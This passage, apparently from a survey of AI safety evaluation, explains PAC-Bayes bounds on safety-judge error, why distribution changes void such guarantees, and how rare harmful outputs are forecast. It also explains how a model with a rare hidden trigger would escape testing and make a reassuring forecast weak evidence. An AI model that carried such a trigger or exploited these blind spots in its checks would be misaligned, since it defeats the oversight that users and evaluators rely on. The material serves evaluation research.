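Lamb and colleagues bound the last term using PAC-Bayes. They tested five safety judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four labeled datasets, the smallest of which had 792 examples. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset with about 300,000 examples, they certified upper bounds on the error rate of 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. The usual way of fine-tuning a judge gave no useful bound even on BeaverTails, because describing the changes it made to the judge took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

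If the certified judge error is 17% and the judge flags only 1% of a system's answers, the inequality still allows up to 18% of them to be harmful. The error rate also combines missed harm with false alarms. If 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of only 5%.

The two terms are hard to combine in practice because each guarantee applies to its own distribution:

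| What the guarantee bounds | Who chose the distribution | Changes that void it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risky prompts (Wadhwa and colleagues) | The researchers, who combined a few dozen requests with generated instructions | New weights, decoding settings or answer length; different requests or instructions |
| Average guardrail score (Kang and colleagues) | Whoever collects the calibration prompts | New model, guardrail or filter settings; different prompts |
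| Error rate of a judge (Lamb and colleagues) | The makers of the labeled datasets | New answering model, decoding settings or system prompt; different prompts |

Adding a filter changes the answers that reach the judge, so a developer who certified the judge on unfiltered answers has to certify it again. *C-RAG* (2024), an earlier method for models that look up documents before answering, extends its risk bounds to some changes in the distribution.

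### Forecasts beyond the tested prompts

A test of 10,000 prompts provides little information about the worst prompt among the billions that a popular model may receive. Nazeri and colleagues discuss two methods for estimating such rare behavior, one by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton and one by Erik Jones and others.

Jones and his colleagues measure the probability of a harmful answer separately for each tested prompt, then predict how the highest probability will grow as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts, 10⁻⁶ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000. Running each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no harmful answer, but the trend is already visible in the measured probabilities. If the trend continues, the highest probability will be about 1% among 100,000 prompts and close to 100% among a million.

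The prediction is a forecast rather than a certificate because it depends on the assumption that the trend continues. For example, if one prompt in a million contains a trigger that always produces a harmful answer, a sample of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing every such prompt, but a million prompts in use have a 63% chance of including at least one.

Wu and Hilton's methods include importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common during testing and then corrects for the change. If a harmful output has probability 0.1 in the altered test and 10⁻⁷ in reality, each occurrence counts as 10⁻⁶ of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be much too low. This can happen when the altered test makes one type of harmful output common and almost never produces another. The second type would have a very large weight if it appeared, but it will probably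 be missing from the sample.

Nazeri and colleagues object that these estimates have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. They are right about upper bounds, which safety claims need, but importance sampling does support a weak lower bound. An estimate that is never negative and is correct on average has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true value, so dividing it by 20 gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. For example, an estimate of one in a million would imply, with 95% confidence, that the real risk is above one in 20 million.

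A forecast that predicts a dangerous answer within the first day of use can be a good reason to delay a release and investigate, even without a proof. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because it would be the same if the model had a rare trigger that none of the tested prompts contained. Testers can check a forecast against results on a larger set of prompts, but only up to the size of that set.
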